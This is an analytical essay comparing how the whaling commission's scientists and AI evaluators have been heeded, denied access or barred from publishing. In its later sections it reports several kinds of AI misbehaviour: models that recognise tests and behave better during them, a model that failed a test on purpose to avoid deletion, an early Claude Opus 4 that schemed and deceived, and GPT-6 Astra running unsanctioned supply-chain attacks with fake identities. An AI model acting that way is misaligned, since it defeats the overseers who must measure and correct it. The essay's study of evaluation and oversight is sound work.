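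The Committee's influence on this hunt grew afterwards. In 2002 the Commission accepted a Strike Limit Algorithm for bowheads. A strike is any harpoon hit, whether or not the hunters land the whale. Scientists enter the survey estimates and the number of whales the community needs, and the algorithm allows the full number unless that would put the stock at risk. Like the RMP, it went through simulation trials before anyone used it. Alaskan and Russian whalers together may now strike up to 67 bowheads a year, about 0.4% of the 2011 population.

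By 2024 the Committee had six of these procedures for different hunts. That year it advised that none of the existing subsistence limits would harm the stocks, and the Commission extended them all for six years by consensus. The Schedule allowed this extension only if the hunts stayed the same and the Committee found that they would do no harm. Nick Gales, the acting chair, recalled how difficult the subject had been in 2018 and said the decision showed trust.

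Neither the refusal in 1977 nor the bad estimate stopped this. The United States wanted a defensible quota, so it had reason to support better surveys, and the whalers had reason to help researchers count whales properly. Most other governments did not object to the hunt itself, so they had little need to contest the numbers.

### Greenland's request in 2012

The Committee's approval was not enough when governments objected to a hunt. In 2012 Denmark asked the Commission for a larger subsistence quota on Greenland's behalf. The Committee complained that Greenland had supplied too little data but agreed that the proposed catches were likely to be sustainable, according to the UK Government's *64th Annual Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC)* (2012).

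Several governments replied that Greenland had not shown it needed the extra whales. Investigators had found whale meat on sale in supermarkets and in restaurants that served tourists, which made part of the hunt look commercial. Other European governments pressed Denmark to ask for less. Denmark refused and lost the vote, which left Greenland with no quota.

At the same meeting, members voted 48 to 10 to renew the quotas of Alaska, the Russian region of Chukotka, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. Britain also thought St Vincent's hunt was too commercial and its data poor, but it voted for the package. The Commission was clearly not judging hunts by sustainability alone. It could reasonably ask whether Greenland needed the whales, since the exemption exists to meet such needs and counting whales cannot answer that question. Greenland hunted without the Commission's approval until 2014, when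 the Commission gave it new limits for four years.

### Warnings about dolphins and porpoises

Governments that oppose whaling have also ignored the Committee when its advice would have restricted their own fishing. The Māui dolphin lives only off the west coast of New Zealand's North Island and can drown in fishing nets. According to the UK Government report, in 2012 the Committee expressed particular concern about the dolphin's low numbers and concluded that it might need more protection.

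The Committee repeated its warnings in later years, according to the Daily Blog headline *International Whaling Commission repeats warnings on Māui and Hector's dolphins*. It wanted New Zealand to ban gillnets and trawling throughout the Māui dolphin's range. New Zealand extended its fishing restrictions in 2020 but did not impose a full ban. A survey soon afterwards estimated the population at about 54, not counting calves. At the Commission's 2024 meeting, New Zealand joined other governments in commending the Committee and requesting a larger budget for it.

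The Committee began expressing concern about the vaquita, a small porpoise in the Gulf of California, in 1990. Mexico created a reserve in 1993 and a refuge in 2005, and banned gillnets for two years in 2015. By 2016 only about 60 vaquitas remained, over 90% fewer than in 1997, according to Galletti Vernazzani and colleagues.

The Committee's warnings about the baiji, a dolphin in China's Yangtze River, were less consistent. It congratulated China on its conservation efforts in 2003 and did not express serious concern in 2005. By 2007 scientists considered the species functionally extinct, and the Committee complained that two decades of discussion had led to little action. Its advice may have been too late and too polite to help, whereas its advice on the vaquita and the Māui dolphin was refused.

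These striking cases are not a fair sample, because people write about a recommendation more often when a species is disappearing. Someone could draw a better sample from the IWC's public database of recommendations. No published study appears to have counted how many of the Committee's recommendations governments carried out. Galletti Vernazzani and colleagues counted what the Committee said, so their count cannot show whether governments acted on it. They found at least 36 standard expressions in the Committee's reports, from "notes" to "strongly recommends", and suggest that it make its advice clearer.

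### The Hobart meeting

The Commission's meeting in Hobart in September and October 2026 followed the same pattern. Kessler reports in Mongabay that members approved non-binding resolutions on ships that hit whales, on strandings, and on the trade in fish swim bladders. The nets that catch fish for this trade also drown vaquitas, a danger the Committee knew well. Switzerland withdrew a resolution against hunting dolphins and small whales, according to *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (Kämmerer, 2026), written for the campaign group Pro Wildlife.

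A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed again in Hobart. In 2024, its supporters had told the Commission that the Committee endorsed it, and it received 40 votes to 14, with 3 abstentions, one short of the 41 it needed. This time it fell four votes short, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). The newspaper reports that Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, were absent, which contradicts Mongabay's statement that all 89 members sent delegates.

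The blocked sanctuary proposal is weak evidence of how members treat scientific advice. Norway argued in 2024 that the sanctuary would be redundant, since the moratorium already covered the area and nobody planned to hunt there. Most governments agreed with the Committee, but the three-fourths rule let a minority block them.

### Credibility and money

Nobody has surveyed how far governments or the public believe the Committee, so the evidence on its credibility is indirect. Attendance grew roughly sevenfold between 1976 and 2004, which rules out a mass departure after the refusals of the 1960s and 1993. This growth does not prove that the Committee's reputation improved, because governments may have sent more scientists to win arguments, and the agenda had expanded to subjects such as whale watching and pollution, which needed other specialists.

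Opinion of the Committee is predictably divided. At the 2024 meeting Argentina called it "the backbone of the Commission", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), while Antigua and Barbuda, which wants to lift the moratorium, accused it of "systematically ignoring" the Commission's concerns. But some critics of the Commission still trust the Committee's methods. Norway (2025) told a meeting of the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission that the whaling commission's work since 1982 was "an example of how an international organization shall not work", yet it calculates its quotas with the procedure that the whaling commission's scientists designed.

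The Committee's credibility therefore did not rise and fall with its influence. The Committee lost most of its influence over commercial quotas in the Commission, yet whaling countries adopted its method, the Revised Management Procedure (RMP). Its influence on subsistence quotas grew, even after a serious mistake. New Zealand praised its work but did not fully follow its advice on dolphins. If being overruled destroyed advisers' credibility, the Committee should have lost credibility most clearly where its advice was refused, and the whaling countries' use of the RMP is strong evidence that it did not.

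A shortage of money may damage the Committee's standing more than being overruled. In 2024 its leaders told the Commission that the Committee's research budget had been cut by 30% and its meeting budget by 62%. They warned that further large cuts would permanently damage the IWC's credibility. The Committee had met every year since 1950 but now holds its full meeting every two years. Rojas Urrego (2026), in *33rd Council of NAMMCO*, reports that it held no full meeting in 2025, although smaller groups kept working and one endorsed new whale counts for Greenland.

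The cuts probably had more to do with the IWC's general finances than with anger at the scientists. In Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda tried and failed to stop an increase in the IWC's budget, according to *IWC70*, a statement from OceanCare, which campaigns against whaling. But a committee with less money will assess fewer stocks, as the unanswered question about fin whales suggests. Governments could then reasonably question its advice because its evidence was out of date.

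## Whether AI evaluators keep their access and their freedom to publish

The whaling commission's scientists published their findings, so everyone could see when the Commission overruled them. AI evaluators may run into trouble before their advice reaches decision-makers, because they cannot get a model to test, cannot trust how it behaves in the test, or have to keep the results to themselves. If these are the usual problems, a law that made their advice binding would achieve little on its own, because there would be little advice to enforce.

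### False catch reports

The Scientific Committee had bad evidence for decades without knowing how bad it was. EIA's *Whaling Commission is marking its 70th anniversary* (2016) estimates that Soviet whalers killed 178,726 more whales than they reported. EIA campaigns against whaling, and the estimate is surely less exact than it looks, but it exceeds the roughly 150,000 fin whales that all the Antarctic factory fleets reported in the six seasons after scientists called the catch dangerously high in 1957. The extent of the deception came out only in 1994.

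The hidden catch included many humpbacks, whose Antarctic populations crashed. The Commission's 1963 ban on hunting them could not protect them if a fleet killed them in secret.

When fleets report fewer kills than they made, scientists can underestimate how many whales are left. Suppose a boat's daily catch is proportional to the number of whales alive, and ignore births and natural deaths. The daily catch halves after the fleets have reported 10,000 kills. Scientists conclude that half the whales are gone, so the stock began at 20,000 and 10,000 are left. But if the fleets actually killed 15,000, the stock began at 30,000 and 15,000 are left.

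The scientists would make a different mistake if they counted the living whales. A perfect survey would find 15,000. They would add the 10,000 reported kills, put the original stock at 25,000, and think that 60% of it was left.

| | Original stock | Whales left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 30,000 | 15,000 | 50% |
| Estimate from daily catch and reported kills | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
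| Estimate from a survey and reported kills | 25,000 | 15,000 | 60% |

The estimate from daily catch would, if anything, make the scientists too cautious, because they would underestimate the number of whales. The estimate from a survey is more dangerous, because hidden catches could reopen a hunt that accurate figures would have kept closed. Both the New Management Procedure and the later Revised Management Procedure would allow hunting of such a stock at 60% of its original size but not at 50%.

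Scientists who used both methods would notice that the results disagreed. They might suspect the catch reports, but they could also blame the weather, the survey or a change in the boats.

An AI evaluator with access to a model can run its own tests, and in this respect it is better placed than the whaling scientists, who could not watch every factory ship. Without access, it has only the developer's account of the model and depends on the developer about as much as the scientists depended on the fleets.

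### The dispute over AISI's access

AISI has no legal right to see a model, and in September 2026 it did not get to test several models before their release. By 9 September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting AISI test it first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

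On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

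A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This worry is sensible for a model that can find weaknesses in software, but it applies better to Mythos 5.1, which only a few organisations could use, than to models the companies had already launched.

The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access, which included a chance to attack Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June. The policy may have come from the executive order of 2 June, which gave the US government a head start. Fable 5 came out only a week after the order.

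Anthropic appeared to have complied, according to Politico, but it is less clear what OpenAI did. Both companies declined to comment. The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously after the June export controls.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work, in a story The Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the companies had explained the change by then.

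Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic excluded AISI from Mythos 5.1 for longer than that, starting at least 15 days before the Politico story.

What AISI lost is hard to judge, because American agencies were testing the models and AISI might have found nothing they missed. But a developer can fix a weakness more easily before launch than afterwards, and AISI could not help with that while it waited.

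The dispute weakens the argument that evaluators should remain advisers because developers will share more with a body that cannot punish them. AISI had no power to block these models, and there is no sign that either company feared its findings, but it lost access because another government objected. The whaling countries that withheld their ships' catch records in 1958, by contrast, had a direct interest in the result. A friendly relationship with developers helps overcome that kind of reluctance, but not a request from their own government.

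### Models that recognise a test

Access is less useful if a model behaves differently when evaluators are watching. In an alignment evaluation, testers give a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deceiving its supervisors, and see whether it does. The result applies to ordinary use only if the model would behave the same way there.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI tested this version before the model's release in November 2026, which suggests that the institute had regained access.

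IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests, up from 72% for its predecessor. The increase from 80% to 96% is not a reliable measure of the trend, because the two figures measure different things: a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. The table shows what testers would see in 1,000 tests.

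| Share of tests the model recognises | Times it cheats in 1,000 tests | Apparent rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 20 | 2% |
| 96% | 4 | 0.4% |

In the last case, testers who took the result at face value would report a twenty-fifth of the true rate. This example assumes the worst, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Testers could check by comparing its behaviour in the tests it recognises with its behaviour in the rest. But if it recognises 96% of them, only 40 in every 1,000 go unrecognised, and the testers may not know which 40.

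Evaluators cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations more often than the previous model, but its output disclosed that it thought it was in one in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for the previous model.

If a model deceives its supervisors even though it suspects it is being tested, testers have good reason to worry about what it does elsewhere. Reassuring results are less informative, because the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, yet these are the results a developer most wants to quote. A system card can truthfully state that an outside body found no serious deception, while readers have no way of knowing whether the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

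Tests of ability have a similar problem, because a model can fail on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though it had not been told to preserve itself. A rule barring models above a certain score would have let that model through.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception now need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Apollo earns its income from such evaluations, so it has an interest in more access, but the argument holds up. If a model's behaviour in a test no longer reliably shows how it will behave in use, testers need other evidence, and developers control most of it. Evaluators therefore need developers to share more, at a time when even AISI cannot be sure of getting a model before its release.

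Whaling has no close counterpart to a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. The nearest is the false catch reports, which also gave scientists a clean record they could not easily check. The people who wrote those reports could confess later, as happened after the Soviet Union collapsed, but evaluators cannot expect an equivalent confession about a model's behaviour.

### The order to stop publishing

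CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has had more trouble with publishing than with access. It published some of its findings, including research on security weaknesses in the open models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, until the administration told it to stop in June 2026.

The executive order of 2 June had given a large part of the work to other agencies. It told the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had directed the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The officials who gave that direction included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White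 House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account. Cairncross's office later asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

The Journal linked the instruction to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, asked about the instruction, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI programme.

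Security is a good reason to withhold some findings. A detailed report on how a model broke into a computer system could help someone repeat the attack, and a report on a weak safeguard could show people how to get past it. But security does not obviously justify withholding everything. The centre could publish a model's overall score without the method, or delay a report until the developer had fixed the weakness.

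The AI Security Institute (AISI) has managed to publish on the same subjects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology. In June 2026, the same month the American centre received its instruction, AISI published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. AISI also withholds details, and outsiders cannot judge whether it withholds the right ones. Still, its record suggests that a government can protect dangerous information without stopping all publication.

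On 30 June Ted Budd, a North Carolina senator from the president's own Republican party, wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, printed in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supports the NSA's classified work and doesn't ask for the release of secrets. He argues that published findings help other researchers improve their tests and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had also called for a stronger centre.

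The pause has continued past the deadline that first seemed to explain it. The executive order required a framework for voluntary testing, and a White House official said in early August that the government had completed it on time and was discussing what to do next (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). That month, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press reported, in the story carried by ABC News, that the centre was still not publishing its research. Officials may think they are still carrying out the order, but they have given no public date for the pause to end.

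### Directors and money

The centre also lacked steady leadership in this period. Collin Burns was director for four days in April. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then.

The centre's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, limits how many models it can test and how thoroughly, but does not stop it from publishing. An acting director who also runs another institute may find it harder to resist an instruction from the White House. There is no evidence that Fall tried to resist the order to stop publishing, or that the order had anything to do with the resignation.

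### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration has not published the voluntary testing framework either. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and developers choose whether to take part. Large companies have read the framework in a preview, but the government largely left out developers of open-source models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). By early September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the government to publish the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

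Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had asked for the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It then sued to enforce the request and announced the lawsuit on 2 September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

The government soon released 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic who received them from Protect Democracy, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse, the documents naming the "trusted partners" who receive models early, and the legal authority for the scheme.

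On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September.

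The government cited three exemptions for the seven-page framework, covering classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged government documents, such as advice officials give one another before a decision. The first two could well apply to a document about cyberattacks. The third is harder to apply to a framework that officials had described as complete, though a court might accept it for part of the text.

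Tests are often kept secret so that the people taking them can't prepare. That reason is weak here if the largest developers have already read the framework. The tests may be in a separate classified document, and the government could then publish the framework without revealing them. Readers would at least learn who runs the tests, what happens after a bad result and whether CAISSI is involved.

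Marcus describes the framework as secret regulation that determines which models developers may release. This claims more than the public evidence supports, since the scheme is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing power. But the secrecy makes it hard to show that Marcus is wrong. A voluntary test can work like a licence if companies believe the government will punish those who skip it, and outsiders cannot see what the government has told companies to expect.

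### What closeness to the president could bring

CAISSI's reported informal channel to the White House could strengthen or weaken the centre. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer specific questions, but said that the president had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked a council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

Supporters hope the line will bring the centre prominence and money, which is more plausible than it may sound. If the centre's director had talked regularly to the people who decided on June's export controls, they might have learned sooner that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. A published report might not have reached them in time.

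Critics fear that the White House will tone down findings to suit the technology industry, but it could also press for harsher ones if officials wanted a reason to act against a company they disliked. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests have already undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

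Supporters expect the centre to gain influence and critics expect it to lose credibility, and both could be right. A private briefing can change a president's mind even if nobody else would have believed the adviser. But the centre's influence over everyone else depends on its credibility. A bank deciding whether to use a model does not see the briefing, so if the White House later announces that the centre found the model safe, the bank cannot check that claim.

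The American centre's closeness to the White House would do less harm if the centre were publishing its findings. Outsiders could then compare them with the White House's decisions, and staff could point to the published text if an official misrepresented it. Because the centre communicates informally with the White House and has stopped publishing, outsiders have more reason to suspect interference, and the centre would find it harder to disprove. No one has produced evidence that the White House has changed a finding.

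### How the Scientific Committee kept its voice

The Scientific Committee's members come from many governments, and its published reports include their disagreements. The Commission has narrowed the Committee's agenda and cut its budget, but no single government can stop the Committee from publishing. Japan could not suppress the criticism of its special permits, and Australia could later use that criticism in court.

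CAISI stopped publishing because a few officials of one government told it to. They did not need to win a vote or persuade a foreign government, and no outside scientist could publish a dissent in the same report. American test results might still reach the public through a developer's system card, but the developer decides what to include.

An international membership protects a committee's freedom to speak better than it protects the accuracy of its evidence. The Soviet Union gave the Scientific Committee false figures for decades, even though the Committee's members came from many countries, and publishing estimates based on those figures spread the error.

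AISI and CAISSI have had nearly opposite problems. AISI can publish, but it depends on foreign companies and their government for its most important evidence. CAISSI belongs to the government that wants to see the models first, but its recent findings stay inside that government. AISI's publications partly make up for this, since it tests many of the same models. If the White House's September request had lasted, it could have removed that source of findings too.

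### Which of the four failures the AI record contains

Of the four ways advice can fail, the inability to publish has the clearest AI example, which is CAISSI. The centre was ordered to stop publishing, possibly for security reasons, but the order applied to its public reports in general, not only to the dangerous parts.

The next problem is lack of evidence, and test recognition is probably a more serious case of it than the September dispute. AISI got its access back within weeks, but nobody has a complete remedy for models that suspect they are being tested. Test recognition can also make advice vague. A careful evaluator may have to write that it saw no deception but cannot tell whether the model was behaving normally. That gives an official about as much to act on as the whaling scientists' 1957 warning, which didn't include a number.

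It is hard to find a public record of officials outright rejecting advice from either of the two government bodies. No document shows CAISSI recommending against a release and officials overruling it. This doesn't mean that such rejections are rare. Historians know how often the whaling commission rejected advice because the Committee published the advice and the Commission recorded its votes. If CAISSI had warned the White House about a model in July and officials had ignored the warning, the public would still have seen only a centre that published nothing.

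## What AI developers do with evaluators' recommendations

Private evaluators have left a better public record of their advice than the British and American governments' testing bodies. In 2025 and 2026, developers accepted many of the private evaluators' recommendations about how to test a model or describe its risks. There seems to be only one public case of an outside evaluator advising a developer not to deploy a model, and that developer then released a later version. No developer is publicly known to have released the same version that an outside evaluator had advised it to withhold.

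### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic disclosed this when it released the finished model in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

In a system card passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that an early version of the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI. It had probably learned this from published transcripts of Anthropic's deception research in its training data. This may explain some of what Apollo saw.

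Apollo apparently did not test the final version, so it could not confirm that Anthropic had solved the problem. METR looked into it later. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo and shared unpublished evidence about the deceptive persona and the measures taken against it. In October, five months after the release, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was low, partly because the model wasn't very capable.

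It is unclear whether Anthropic followed Apollo's advice. It did not release the version Apollo had warned about, but companies don't usually sell early versions, so the advice may not have changed its plans. If Apollo had tested the final model, repeated its warning and been ignored, that would have been a clear refusal.

### The safety tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it could not recall afterwards. Before the release, its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained model still performed worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold. These results contributed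 to the decision to release gpt-oss.

METR (2025) and other outside reviewers advised OpenAI on how to run these tests. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days and that concerned better testing for catastrophic risks. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI adopted these:

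| Kind of recommendation | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full ability | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

OpenAI counted nine adopted recommendations rather than eight. METR regarded one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI also gave reasons for declining the others.

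Some of the accepted advice could have changed the result. For example, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version had overstated models' scores, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. The score mattered because o3 had already beaten human experts on the other three biology tests.

OpenAI did not fully accept one urgent recommendation, which was to set out clear criteria for rating a model "High". It replied that it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

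OpenAI was right that a single test score can mislead, but it could have published the thresholds and explained any decision to depart from them. Publishing them would have taken little work, though it would have made a bad result harder to explain away. Japan had a similar reason in 1960 for not wanting to promise to follow scientific advice before seeing it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

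Anthropic has had METR review at least three reports on the dangers of its models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes itself as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. METR called a weakness "significant" if it cast real doubt on a claim and "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. METR updated its reviews as Anthropic revised the reports.

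| Report | Significant issues, before and after | Minor issues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

For the 2026 reports, each earlier figure is the number of issues that remained plus the number METR removed. Some of the issues left in the 2025 review were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original ones than the table suggests. The last row is based on the assumption that Anthropic made the changes METR expected.

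METR's questions sometimes led Anthropic to discover its mistakes. In 2025 METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its reasons. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that its answer might be wrong, and revised its report.

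Anthropic was slower to resolve problems that required new research. In October 2025 METR warned that Opus 4 might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic had allowed for in its report, and suggested measuring how well models could tell a test from real use. The following March, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was still asking Anthropic to investigate how far this affected its results. METR also recommended monitoring close to 100% of the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rather than 10%. That would be a continuing expense, and there seems to be no public record of whether Anthropic agreed.

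A dispute over a staff survey shows most clearly how correcting a report differs from doing more research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five did not initially choose the lowest answer, "unlikely". After following up with them, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said that it didn't. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

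METR's other objections to the survey remained. Employees who chose "unlikely" could have meant any probability below 50%, so their answers were a poor basis for calling a risk very low. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. To fix these problems, Anthropic would have had to run a better survey or find other evidence.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and the model's record in public use rather than on Anthropic's report. After months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about sabotage if the model had not been in use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. METR completed all three reviews after the models were released, so its advice could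 not have delayed the releases.

### Conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested it for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into a software project that other programs rely on. In the simulations, AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity test, but it sometimes attacked outside projects. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities to submit malicious code and, in some runs, argued against accurate security reviews.

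OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page calls the model "our most aligned model", citing a different test of whether it would exceed its authority. The two tests ranked the new model and its predecessor in opposite orders:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: carried out a full supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results could be right, because the models faced different situations. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. But a customer who read only the launch page would have thought the new model was much better at respecting limits.

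A simple change to the instructions reduced the attacks but did not end them. AISI reran the ten scenarios most likely to cause trouble, this time telling the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

AISI published its findings in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. OpenAI must have received some outside results sooner, because its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated launch day, has sections on tests by AISI and Apollo. There is no public sign that AISI advised OpenAI to delay the model. Ministers had said that AISI would not be responsible for release decisions, so it may have reported its findings without recommending anything. In that case, OpenAI released a model with a worrying test result but did not reject any advice.

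### The model OpenAI held back

On the day AISI published its findings, OpenAI said that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Compared with earlier models, it was more persistent at completing tasks, but it also deceived people more and was more inclined to exceed its instructions.

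The decision was expensive for OpenAI, which had planned to release the model in October and announced the delay the day before its annual conference for software developers. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson doubts that the decision was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

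If a test result led a company to delay a model it wanted to release, that would be a counterexample to pessimism about scientific advice. OpenAI's delay comes close, but the company was also under other pressure. It had recently disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another incident might have harmed OpenAI more than a late release.

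The researchers who raised the concerns worked for the company. They may have known more about the model than an outsider could learn in a few weeks, and managers may have trusted them more. The case therefore suggests that a developer will sometimes accept advice that is expensive to follow, but not that it will accept such advice from an outside evaluator. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

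### Whether acceptance falls as the cost rises

The whaling countries accepted small cuts in the Antarctic quota much more readily than large ones. AI developers may behave in the same way, but there are too few public cases of expensive advice to be sure. The outside evaluators' cases are:

| Advice | Likely cost to the developer | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Fix weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents | Usually low | Fixed some |
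| Correct or clarify a risk report | Low | Made many of the changes |
| Improve the gpt-oss tests or add new ones | Low to moderate | Adopted 7 of 13 recommendations |
| Publish the criteria for a "High" rating | Little work, but less freedom later | Did not publish them |
| Investigate whether models recognise tests | Moderate, since it requires research | Had not resolved the issue five months later |
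| Do not deploy the early Claude Opus 4 | Possibly none | Released a later version |

The first row comes from METR (2026), which reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report. Developers have good reason to welcome this kind of advice, because it improves their product and they can act on it without postponing a release.

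OpenAI adopted five of METR's six urgent recommendations on gpt-oss but only three of the other eleven, although all of them were supposed to fit into 14 business days. It seems to have considered how useful the advice was as well as how much work it would take. The refusal to publish the danger criteria also suggests that a developer can care more about keeping its freedom to decide later than about saving staff time.

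### Gaps in the public record

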